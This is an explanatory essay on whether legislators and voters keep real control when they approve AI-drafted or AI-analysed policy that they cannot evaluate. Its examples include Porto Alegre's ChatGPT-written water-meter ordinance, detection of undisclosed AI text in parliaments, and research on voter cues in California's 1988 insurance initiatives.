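# Democratic approval of AI policy recommendations that citizens cannot evaluate

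## What it means to approve a recommendation one cannot check

Democratic approval of an AI policy recommendation is a vote, by citizens or by a legislature, on a policy that rests on analysis by an AI system. Suppose a country's state pension fund will run out of money in about fifteen years. The finance ministry gives an AI system the fund's accounts, the population forecasts and the tax code, and asks it to fix the shortfall. The system produces a bill with nine linked changes to contribution rates, retirement ages and the fund's investments, along with several thousand pages of modelling. The nine changes work only as a set, so the government allows no amendments. Members of parliament have three weeks before they vote yes or no.

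If legislators pass a bill when none of them can tell whether the modelling behind it is right, they have still made a law in the proper way. It is unclear whether they have also governed, or only formally approved a decision that the ministry and its software had in effect already made.

### Three ways of being unable to evaluate

"Cannot evaluate" covers several predicaments, and it matters a good deal which one the members are in.

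Often people cannot check a recommendation only because they lack the time. A legislator who votes on a 900-page budget has probably not read it, but could. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on what happens to theories of government when rulers are far more capable than the people they rule, gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult to read but which a diligent reader can finish and evaluate. Legislatures deal with the lack of time by dividing the reading among committees. Some places also use a lottery to choose a small group of citizens, called a mini-public, who study an issue and report to the wider public.

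Sometimes more time would not help much, because people lack the training. Few voters could assess a central bank's reasons for raising interest rates even with a free month to do it. Economists outside the bank can, and some of them work for the legislature. Voters can then rely on a cue, a simple fact such as who endorses a measure, instead of knowing what the measure contains.

The pension bill could be something else again. Suppose the ministry publishes every page of the modelling, the best actuaries in the country spend a year on it, and they still cannot say why the nine changes work together. Reasoning of this kind is opaque: the people bound by its result cannot follow it, even after publication. (Rost uses the words a little differently, keeping "opacity" for reasoning that better tools for inspecting AI systems may yet lay open, and "incomprehensibility" for steps that exceed what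 human minds can follow at all.)

A secret system can look the same from the outside as one too complex to understand, but secrecy is much easier to fix. Courts in Wisconsin used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants could not examine how it worked because the developer claimed this was a trade secret. As Rost points out, COMPAS was a simple statistical model, well within human understanding. Disclosing how it worked would have been enough. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed the program's use without disclosure but required warnings to judges about its limits.

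### Why it matters that some human can check

Approving a recommendation may feel much the same to a voter whether she lacks the time or training to check it or no human can check it, because she is trusting somebody in either case. When voters lack only time or training, the trust passes from person to person until it reaches someone who has checked the analysis, such as a committee clerk, an opposition economist or a professor hostile to the ministry. These people can disagree in public, and a voter can use their disagreement without following the analysis herself. When no human can follow the analysis, the chain of trust ends at the AI system. Actuaries may still endorse the pension bill, but they can vouch only for the system's record or the way the ministry used it, not for the reasoning.

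Rost argues that one check on an institution can fail while the others hold. A central bank, for example, may explain itself badly and still have to answer to a legislative committee, and politicians can still replace its leaders. But if the overseers have no independent means of judging the work, all the checks weaken at once, because each depends on that ability.

Mathematics now has a real case, or something close to one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, which would take sixteen years to read at ten pages a day (Landymore,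 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). "We don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard is quoted as saying in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

The people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics still certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day, and they had good grounds. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists their checks. Human experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

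That did not satisfy the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could claim to understand the document or to be responsible for it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people to count as one. Their objection would stand however many checkers passed the code, but it may be temporary. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that distilling the ideas will take years, which suggests that "no human can follow it" sometimes means "not yet". A parliament that has three weeks to decide cannot wait that long.

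The pension bill is harder to check than the proof. Mathematicians could do without understanding the proof for the time being because they had a mechanical check. No program can certify that a pension reform will work, because that depends on how millions of people will work, save and raise children over several decades. Much of the evidence will come in long after the vote.

How much of this is still hypothetical depends on what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot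 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. Models lag on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff rated none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them as useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

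Pension policy is mostly a matter of judgment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no algorithm can score, and both are true of pension reform. So a specialist with enough time can probably still follow most of the policy analysis that AI systems write today. But time horizons are doubling several times a year, so it would be rash to assume that specialists will be able to keep up for long.

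### Approving, ruling and choosing goals

The vote on the pension bill is a ratification, meaning a binding yes or no, by voters or a legislature, to a proposal that someone else has prepared. The European Union's Early Warning System does not give national parliaments a ratification vote, because their objections cannot by themselves stop a law. Parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law belongs at national level, and if enough of them object, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action and the Commission withdrew it, but Rost notes that the Commission gave a different reason, the lack of support among member governments.

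Legitimacy is a right to rule, and ruling well does not by itself confer it. Someone who would manage a neighbour's savings better than the neighbour does has no right to take over the account. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone should be in charge because they know best. Some philosophers do tie legitimacy to just outcomes, but even they need a way to tell, independently of the ruler, whether the outcomes are just.

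Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks whether the people subject to a power can recognize it as rightful. Abiri argues that this depends partly on whether they are given reasons they can understand, and that without such reasons even an accurate decision will look arbitrary to them. Abiri allows that "credible substitutes" for reasons may also work. Philosophers of public justification disagree about whether a vote can be such a substitute when the voters don't understand the analysis.

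In the case of the pension bill, the AI system is formally only an adviser (the person, body or system whose analysis stands behind a proposal), and advisers need no right to rule. Parliament has that right and used it. The Wisconsin court made the same distinction when it let COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost comments that the distinction holds as long as judges can still form their own view. Rost is mainly concerned with AI systems that would hold binding authority themselves, a more extreme arrangement than a vote in parliament, but the comment also applies to parliament. If members have no basis for departing from the advice, calling the system an adviser describes little more than the procedure.

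One common answer is to divide the work. Citizens and their representatives choose the goals, experts choose the means, and nobody needs to follow the means in detail. Parliaments do this formally when they give an independent agency a mandate to pursue a goal and let it decide alone within set limits. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar split in the company's own laboratories, where AI agents carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Riemann proof is an especially clear example, because humans vetted the statement and machines checked the proof.

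Pension changes do not divide so neatly into goals and means. If one of the nine changes raises the retirement age from 66 to 68, it helps balance the fund, but it also takes more from roofers than from professors, because people in heavy manual work tend to wear out sooner and die younger. Somebody ought to decide whether that is acceptable. If the choice is part of a model that no one can follow, the members who set the goal may never find out that they made it. Stating the goal more precisely helps only up to a point. Rost worries that a sufficiently capable system would understand better than its overseers whether a given target captures what they care about, which would leave them poorly placed to correct the target.

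AI safety researchers study the technical side of the same problem, which they call scalable oversight. They look for methods that let people judge the work of an AI system more capable than they are.

### Four questions to ask of any such vote

Whether the members were in charge depends only partly on how much they understood. They may have had no real choice even if they followed every page, or have been free to refuse even if they followed none. Four questions help establish how much control they had: who wrote the options, what the approvers could check, what would have happened if they had refused, and whether anyone could have undone the decision afterwards. The same questions apply to the pension bill, a local school budget, and a patient's consent to surgery.

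The agenda setter is whoever decides which options go to the vote. In the pension case, the AI system may have shared this role with the ministry, which asked for a single repair. The system could have evaluated hundreds of packages and dropped, say, every one that taxed inheritances before any official saw a draft. Parliament would have more say if it chose among three plans than if it voted on one, but the gain would be smaller than it seems if the same system wrote all three to the same instructions.

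Members can check a good deal without evaluating the analysis itself. They can find out whether the model was given the real accounts, whether the text of the bill matches the plan, who pays more in the first year, which unions and employers support it, and how the system's earlier forecasts turned out. These checks can expose some of the ways a plan can go wrong, but they can't show that it will work. The record of past forecasts deserves some caution, because a large reform changes the conditions under which people would judge it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the country had voted No.

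How freely members can reject a bill depends on the fallback, which is what happens if they vote No. If the present law stays in force for another year while the ministry tries again, they can reject the bill on suspicion alone. If the fund stops paying in January, they can hardly reject it, and even a majority of ninety per cent would be very weak evidence of what they thought of the plan. Much of this depends on timing, which the government usually controls. Members have a freer choice on the same bill fifteen years before the money runs out than fifteen weeks before.

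Reversibility is the practical ability to undo a decision, without unacceptable loss, after its effects have shown. The pension bill is partly reversible. Parliament can restore the old contribution rate in the next budget, but it cannot give two years of retirement back to people who have already worked them. If the fund has sold its forests to buy shares, buying them back may cost more than the reform saved. Rost adds that using the power to reverse must not require abilities greater than those of the people who hold it. The Roman republic met this condition by appointing its emergency dictators for six months at most, a limit anyone could check. A pension law that lapses after five years unless parliament renews it would have the same merit, provided that members could tell by then whether it was working.

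## Councils and parliaments voting on text written by AI

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, voted unanimously for an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted. Of the 36 councillors, only the one who proposed it knew that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance fits on a single page and anyone can follow it, so the councillors were far better placed to evaluate it than the members of parliament were to evaluate the pension bill.

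### The water-meter ordinance

Thieves in Porto Alegre were stealing water meters from front yards, and the municipal water department, DMAE, charged residents for the replacements. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor who wanted to end these charges, asked DMAE for help with a bill and got no reply, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. In June 2023 he typed one 49-word sentence into ChatGPT, asking for a municipal bill, originating with the council and not the mayor, to stop DMAE from charging property owners to replace stolen meters.

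About fifteen seconds later he had eight articles and a written justification. A document on the website of Porto Alegre's city council, the Câmara Municipal, shows ChatGPT's articles beside the version that the council's drafting office made from them, so readers can see what each contributed.

Rosário had asked only for the ban. ChatGPT added a duty on owners to report the theft immediately and a 30-day deadline for DMAE to install a new meter. If DMAE missed the deadline, the owner would pay no water bills for the time without a meter. According to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which draws on a Washington Post report, Rosário had thought of neither the deadline nor the waiver. He kept both. ChatGPT also added a clause letting DMAE charge owners whose negligence had made the theft possible. That clause drew less comment, although it works against some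 of the people Rosário meant to protect.

Rosário filed ChatGPT's text unchanged on 7 June, but the council voted on a revised version. An Associated Press story that Fox News carried reported that he put the bill to his colleagues "without making a single change", which is true only of the text he filed. The drafting office noticed that the justification broke off mid-sentence, because ChatGPT had reached its length limit, and Rosário went back to ChatGPT for a shorter one. The office then rewrote the articles as an amendment to a 1987 law. It replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", which seems to bring in tenants, and cut an article that let DMAE make further rules. The law that the mayor signed on 23 November, Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), has the office's wording, but all its main provisions are ChatGPT's.

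In Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), the council's lawyers found the bill lawful. They also noted, citing court rulings, that the user is normally responsible for the meter, although a law could shift the responsibility to the city. ChatGPT's justification, which the drafting office had left unchanged, claimed instead that DMAE was already responsible for the meter's security, so charging the owner could be unfair. A councillor who read both documents could have seen that the bill's main argument misdescribed the existing law, though it is quite possible that nobody read both. In August the constitution and justice committee cleared the bill by seven votes to none, as Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* records. One of the seven votes was Rosário's.

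On 29 November, six days after the law took effect, Rosário announced on social media who had drafted it.

### Whether the councillors needed to know

Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, called the episode a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws might follow by the same route. He soon told the Associated Press that he had changed his mind because AI drafting was going to be a trend. This does not really answer his worry, since he had feared that more such laws would follow. Another councillor, João Bosco Vaz, wanted the law revoked and thought Rosário should have talked to the others first. Rosário said that colleagues felt duped. Some voters were pleased, including a student who told the Wall Street Journal that he would take artificial intelligence over the intelligence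 of politicians any day.

Rosário defended himself by pointing out that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws it has found online. He has a point, since legislators everywhere put their names to text that assistants and lobbyists wrote. But a law copied from another city has been in force there, so a councillor can ask officials there how it worked. Rosário could not say where ChatGPT found the 30-day deadline. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he told the Wall Street Journal. Without a known source, councillors have no other city to ask about the deadline.

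He also said that the bill would never have come to a vote if he had been open about it, and that residents should not lose a good law to prejudice against its author. He may be right about the residents, but his argument amounts to saying that he hid a fact because it would have changed his colleagues' votes, which is usually a reason to disclose it. Councillors who see a colleague's name on a bill tend to read it less suspiciously, because they assume that somebody has talked to the water department and chosen the deadline for a reason. In this case the water department had not answered, and a chatbot had supplied the deadline.

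In the same year, Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, openly used ChatGPT to help write a bill on regulating AI. He told the Associated Press that text from ChatGPT should carry a mark.

In other respects the vote was about as free as such votes get. The councillors could read every line, and they could repeal the law whenever they liked. A No vote would only have meant that residents went on paying for stolen meters until someone drafted another bill. Reading the text would not have told councillors whether DMAE could replace meters within 30 days, and neither the lawyers nor the constitution committee considered this, because both ruled only on legality. But a councillor could have found out with a phone call. The Porto Alegre case is therefore one of undisclosed authorship, and it offers no evidence about what legislators do with a text that they cannot understand.

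### How far the practice has spread

Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, cites preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, in which 88% of parliaments report using AI. That could mean anything from transcribing debates to writing amendments, so the figure does not show how many votes rest on AI-written text. Rey also describes a meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments, where the discussion suggested that AI use was outpacing the rules for it. Members and staff often use tools that their parliament has not approved, which the meeting's report calls "shadow AI".

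Few councils and parliaments that vote on AI-written text mention that AI wrote it. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues looked for AI-written passages in written statements to the UK Parliament and in motions by members of Sweden's parliament. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before the release of ChatGPT, had an AI model summarise each one, and then had models write a full text from each summary. They used the original and AI-written texts to train a simple program to tell them apart by their words and word pairs. It correctly classified about 95% of English test paragraphs and 97% of Swedish ones.

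The researchers then ran the program on 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. In the latest period, it flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of the British texts and 9.4% of the Swedish ones. Some of these are false alarms, since it also flagged 2.4% and 1.0% in the earliest period, when hardly anyone in politics could have been using AI writing tools. Judging each text as a whole produced almost no false alarms, and this method flagged 2.1% of British texts and 6.5% of Swedish ones in the latest period. None of the texts disclosed AI use. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* adds that the researchers found no significant difference between political parties.

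The rise is too large for the early false-alarm rate to explain, but the exact percentages are less certain. Political language changes, and people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, which would make the program make more mistakes in 2026 than in 2021. The British figure for 2026 covers only four months. The program may also miss lighter use of AI, because it was trained on texts that a model had written in full.

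The study reached the news in September, and the headline of one report, Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), overstates the findings. Suvanto and colleagues tested neither speeches nor laws. British written statements are mostly announcements by ministers, and a Swedish motion is only a suggestion until parliament adopts it. The program's results also don't show whether a member used software to phrase their own idea or got the idea from the software, as happened with the 30-day deadline.

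### The people who check the drafts

Porto Alegre's drafting office caught the broken-off justification and tidied the articles. The US House of Representatives has a much larger drafting office, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, and AI drafts are straining it. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. The claim in its title is the informed impression of one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology, not a measurement. Four congressional staffers told Politico that AI drafting is becoming routine in the House.

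The figures for the office's workload are more reliable, because its head, Warren Burke, gave them in testimony. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It now has 78 attorneys, more than half of whom have served for less than ten years. When a staffer needed several days to write a bad bill, that limited how many bad bills reached these attorneys, but a chatbot removes that limit. Members can still read every line they vote on, but they depend on someone having checked that the text does what it appears to do.

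The European Parliament has faced the same imbalance. Its secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which Parliament's lawyers then needed two days to disprove. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials there have also seen a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. Two days is manageable for one mistaken opinion, but if the pension bill's several thousand pages contained forty such errors, the lawyers would need eighty working days to refute them, far more than the three weeks parliament has.

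Invented reasons for a law are harder to catch than invented laws, which can be looked up. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six AI models to write the official statement of reasons for each of 15 changes to Romanian law. Another AI model then compared the results with the real statements. The three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness. They did well on routine bills, such as those that bring a European directive into national law. For proposals that arose from specific political circumstances, all the models tended to produce plausible reasons with no basis. Stronger models have appeared since, but even a very strong one must be given a senator's reasons for tabling an unusual bill to state them accurately. Other legislators read these statements to find out what a bill is for, and a plausible invented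 reason would mislead them more than having no statement at all.

### What the rules reserve for people

Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, warned its members on 4 November 2026 against relying on AI to write laws. She told them they remain responsible for every decision, and that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for debating it with colleagues. She also said people should be told when AI has been used, so that voters can hold lawmakers to account. Parliament's staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members do not yet have to, and requiring it of them may take a change to Parliament's rules of procedure.

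Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved, and it bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source, however good the document is. Mark Egge, who spoke at a meeting of American state legislatures in July, would instead match the amount of human review to the stakes of each decision. Rey takes this to mean that compulsory review would shrink as AI systems build up a track record. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works with legislatures, proposes permanently reserving some functions for humans, including voting, signing and authenticating the official record.

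A rule like POPVOX's would be easy to enforce, but it would not have changed anything in Porto Alegre, because people voted on the ordinance and a human mayor signed it. The councillors would have learned from a declaration like Chile's that AI had written the text.

Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, tries to divide legislative work by function, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). "Epistemic functions" are gathering, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge, and AI can do much of this work. "Legislative judgment" means deciding the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni would leave all of that to the institutions that hold legislative authority.

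Part of the argument is that laws shape the future while AI draws its knowledge from the past. This looks weak as a claim about ability, because human experts also learn from the past, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 was new. The argument is more convincing as a claim about authority, because past data cannot settle what a country should want next.

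The distinction works well for the water meters. ChatGPT's choice of 30 days was a legislative judgment, because it was a compromise between the department's costs and the residents' patience. But the number was in the text and any councillor could have moved to make it 60, so the council could still make that judgment itself, even if nobody did.

The division between AI analysis and parliamentary judgment is harder to maintain when the analysis leaves only one sensible choice. Suppose the AI system in the pension case compares 400 packages and reports that 399 of them fail. The system has stayed within its role, because comparing packages is an epistemic function. Parliament still makes the final judgment, but it has only one workable package to consider.

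Whether the members have lost anything depends on why the other packages failed. If all 399 would leave the fund empty within fifteen years, the fund's finances have narrowed the choice, and members who vote for the last package are deciding freely in bad circumstances, as legislatures often do. But if 250 of them failed because the system ruled out any rise in contributions above two percentage points, the system has weighed workers' pay against retirement age, which is the balancing of interests that Zamboni reserves for legislators. Members could not tell these cases apart from a report that recommended the surviving package without explaining why the rest were rejected.

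Members could test this by changing the limit and having the system run the comparison again. If the system finds sixty packages once contributions may rise by three points, parliament has a real choice and can see which options the old limit excluded. AI makes such reruns easy, but they help only if somebody knows that the limit exists. In an analysis that no human can follow, the limit may not be stated anywhere and could instead be spread across thousands of small assumptions about what people will tolerate.

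Zamboni's requirement of public justification faces a similar problem. A member who votes for the only remaining package has to tell roofers why they must work until 68. Roofers can dispute the claim that the other plans would have bankrupted the fund, but "the system rejected the other plans" explains only why the member trusted the system. The line between knowledge and judgment therefore holds as long as legislators can see and change the standards the system uses to reject options. Otherwise, they may keep every formal power on Zamboni's list but have very little to judge.

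### What people say they want

In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI, 36.6% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose one that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Most respondents therefore did not commit the expert/boss fallacy of inferring a right to rule from expertise.

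The survey had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and the organisers say it is not a representative opinion poll. They recruited people online through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants were more urban and digitally engaged than the general population, and two thirds were under 35. Such a group may well trust AI more readily than most people do, so 36.6% is a poor estimate of the share among all voters. The figure may also reflect a low opinion of politicians as much as a high opinion of AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a similar division in surveys from the UK and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing decisions over to it.

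The pension bill falls between the two options these respondents were given. Parliament would decide, as most respondents want, but the AI system would not have helped members understand the issues.

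## California's insurance votes of 1988 and the use of endorsements

In November 1988, on the same day as a presidential election, Californians were asked to vote on five rival insurance measures. All five were technical, and several conflicted directly. Few voters can have studied them all, whereas the councillors in Porto Alegre could have read their ordinance in a few minutes. But many voters knew who was behind the measures, and political scientists have argued ever since about how far knowing a measure's backers can replace knowing the law itself.

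### Five measures and 80 million dollars

Car insurance premiums in California had risen by an average of 40% in three years. The state legislature could not agree on a remedy, because under any remedy either the insurers or the trial lawyers who sue on behalf of accident victims would lose money, and both lobbies gave legislators millions of dollars. The fight then moved to ballot initiatives, which are laws that private groups in California can propose and that go to a statewide vote if enough people sign a petition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, the insurers and the lawyers had agreed in 1987 not to field initiatives against each other for five years. Two groups outside the pact soon started campaigns of their own, and each lobby decided it needed its own initiative in self-defence.

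| Proposition | Main backer | What it would have done | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Smaller rate cuts and lighter regulation than 103, discounts for good drivers | about 40% |
| 101 | Harry Miller, an insurer at odds with the rest of the industry | Halve premiums for bodily injury cover, restrict damages for pain and suffering | 13.3% |
| 103 | Consumer advocates, including Ralph Nader | Cut rates by 20%, regulate future rates, make the insurance commissioner an elected post | 51.1% |
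| 104 | Insurance industry | No-fault insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays | 25.3% |
| 106 | Insurance industry | Cap the share of a settlement that lawyers may take as their fee | 46.7% |

The near-final count in the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns* showed only Proposition 103 passing. By then, the two sides of the industry fight had spent more than $81 million, with insurers' side spending over three quarters of it. *Insurance Reform in California*, published by Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, gives a final total of $83.9 million, of which the campaign for 103 spent about $2.9 million.

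Some of the money was spent on misleading voters about who was behind a measure or a recommendation. The committee behind Proposition 101 called itself Consumers for Lower Auto Insurance Rates, but Miller's companies had supplied more than 93% of its first $2 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Funds Insurance Measure* (1988) reported. Registered Democrats received a "California Democratic Voter Manual" that recommended the insurers' positions. It carried the address of the insurers' campaign headquarters, which only an extremely well-informed voter would have recognised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Slate Mailers*. A mailing to Republicans claimed to give the governor's official recommendations. The governor opposed all five measures, but the mailing mentioned only Propositions 100 and 103, the two that the insurers wanted to defeat.

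Insurers paid $87,500 towards more than 200,000 leaflets for homes in South Los Angeles, where both 100 and 103 were popular. The leaflets opposed four of the measures, including the industry's own Proposition 104, and claimed that 103 would "benefit mostly insurance companies". The Los Angeles Times' *Allegations of Fake Mailings Arise in High-Priced Insurance Contests* reports that the apparent purpose was to make the leaflets credible by attacking the insurers too. The lawyers' campaign for Proposition 100 helped pay for a tabloid that ran an article against 103 under the name of Tom Bradley, the mayor of Los Angeles, who had not written it and who supported 103.

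Interested parties had therefore written all five options, and they did not make them easy to compare. Proposition 104 contained clauses that contradicted 103. Under California's constitution, if two conflicting measures both pass, the one with more votes prevails, so a driver who wanted cheaper insurance and voted Yes to both might have helped to cancel 103's rate cut. The official ballot pamphlet warned that 104 would cancel three of its rivals, but only voters who read that far would have seen the warning. Voters could also reject all five measures, which would have left the existing law in place, with its rising premiums, and another initiative could follow at a later election. Some measures would have been easier to undo than others. Proposition 101 would have lapsed at the end of 1992, while 104 would have restricted future insurance laws.

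### Lupia's exit poll

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia examined whether people who knew little about the five measures still voted as better-informed people did. He asked voters who had just cast their ballots which of the propositions would bring in no-fault insurance, which would give discounts to good drivers, which would limit lawyers' fees, and which would ban redlining (charging people more because of where they live). He also asked how they had voted and what position the insurance industry had taken on each measure.

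He then compared three groups of voters. The first knew a good deal about the measures and knew the industry's position. The second knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position, and the third knew neither. The second group voted almost exactly like the first. On Proposition 103, those two groups differed by less than one percentage point, while the third was 49 points away.

A reanalysis of Lupia's data, published 25 years later, found a fault in how he scored knowledge. His four questions had five boxes each, one for every proposition. A perfectly informed voter would have ticked seven of the twenty boxes and left thirteen blank. Lupia gave a point for each correct tick and each correct blank, except that a voter who chose "don't know" got nothing for that question. Ten points were enough to count as well informed. A voter who left every box blank would therefore have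 qualified with thirteen points, while one who chose "don't know" four times would have scored zero. In a simulation, 56% of people who guessed at random, within reason, counted as well informed.

The reanalysis added a point for each correct tick, subtracted one for each wrong tick, and ignored blanks. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each group of poorly informed voters and the well-informed voters who knew the industry's position.

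| Proposition | Knew the industry's position: Lupia's scale | Knew it: corrected scale | Did not know it: Lupia's scale | Did not know it: corrected scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |

So Lupia's main result holds in a weaker form. The scoring partly produced the near-perfect match between the first two groups, but on every measure the poorly informed voters who knew the cue were still much closer to the well informed than the poorly informed voters who did not. They were also closer than a fourth group that Lupia had left out, voters who knew what the propositions contained but not what the insurers wanted.

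The match is harder to interpret. The poll did not assign the cue to anyone, and people who knew the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as by following the news. They and the well-informed voters may also have shared a grudge against insurers. The head of an insurers' association said on election night that "our customers distrust us", and two groups that both vote against whatever insurers like will vote alike whether or not this serves their interests. Lupia's well-informed voters also did not necessarily know very much. They could say which measure contained no-fault insurance, but this does not show that they knew how it would affect their premiums.

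### A vote where the cue made no difference

Lupia's comparison does not include what each voter wanted, so it cannot rule out that both groups voted against their own aims. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (2010), Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tried to fill this gap with their own exit poll on Proposition 7 of 2008, which would have required California's electricity companies to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The companies opposed it, and the campaign against it spent almost $30 million.

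Students interviewed 1,002 voters at 13 polling places in San Diego. Early in the interview they asked whether the voter favoured a large increase in renewable power even if electricity bills went up. Later they asked how the voter had voted on the measure, whether the electricity companies had supported or opposed it, and two factual questions about it. A vote counted as consistent if it matched the voter's answer about renewable power.

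As in Lupia's study, voters who knew the companies' position did about as well as voters who knew the facts. But voters who knew neither did just as well. About a third of those interviewed could answer none of the three knowledge questions, and their votes matched their stated wishes as often as anyone else's, as far as the data could show. The side a voter was on did matter. Among people who favoured renewable power, 35.7% voted No, whereas only 12.5% of those who did not favour it voted Yes. Burnett and colleagues take this as support for the older idea that people vote No to protect themselves when a measure confuses them.

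The study casts doubt on cues but does not show that they are useless. Only 2.4% of voters answered all three questions correctly, so the estimates for the best-informed groups are very rough. Among supporters of renewable power, the estimated rate of consistent voting ranged from 36% in one group to 62% in another, and even these two rates were not statistically distinguishable. Voters may also have used a fact when voting and forgotten it before the interview. And a person can want more renewable power but think Proposition 7 is a bad way to get it, in which case the No vote that the study treats as a mistake was sound. Burnett and McCubbins (2013) reported a similar result in *Gaming Direct Democracy*. They looked at four measures on Indian gaming that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed in 2008 and found that voters who knew of the endorsement differed little from those who did not.

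The wording on the ballot may partly explain the difference from 1988. The title of Proposition 7 began "Renewable energy generation", and most people could tell from that whether they were likely to favour it. In 1988 several rival measures promised drivers cheaper insurance, so voters who wanted cheaper insurance still had to choose between them, and knowing who backed each one helped. A bill to rescue a pension fund is more like the insurance measures, since nearly everyone wants the fund to stay solvent but people disagree about whose plan to trust.

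Another objection to cues is that, even when they work, people can learn from them how to vote without learning what they are giving up. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2001) asked people how far they wanted health-care reform to meet several goals that could not all be met in full. With no guidance, most asked for nearly all of everything. A general warning about conflicts between the goals and an appeal to take the task seriously helped only when combined. When the researchers spelled out the specific conflicts and the options for resolving them, most people accepted trade-offs, and the better educated lost their usual advantage. Kuklinski and colleagues point out that endorsements do not normally supply this kind of information. If the pension bill went to a referendum, a roofer who followed a union's endorsement might cast the vote that suits him best without learning that he had exchanged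 two years of retirement for a safer pension.

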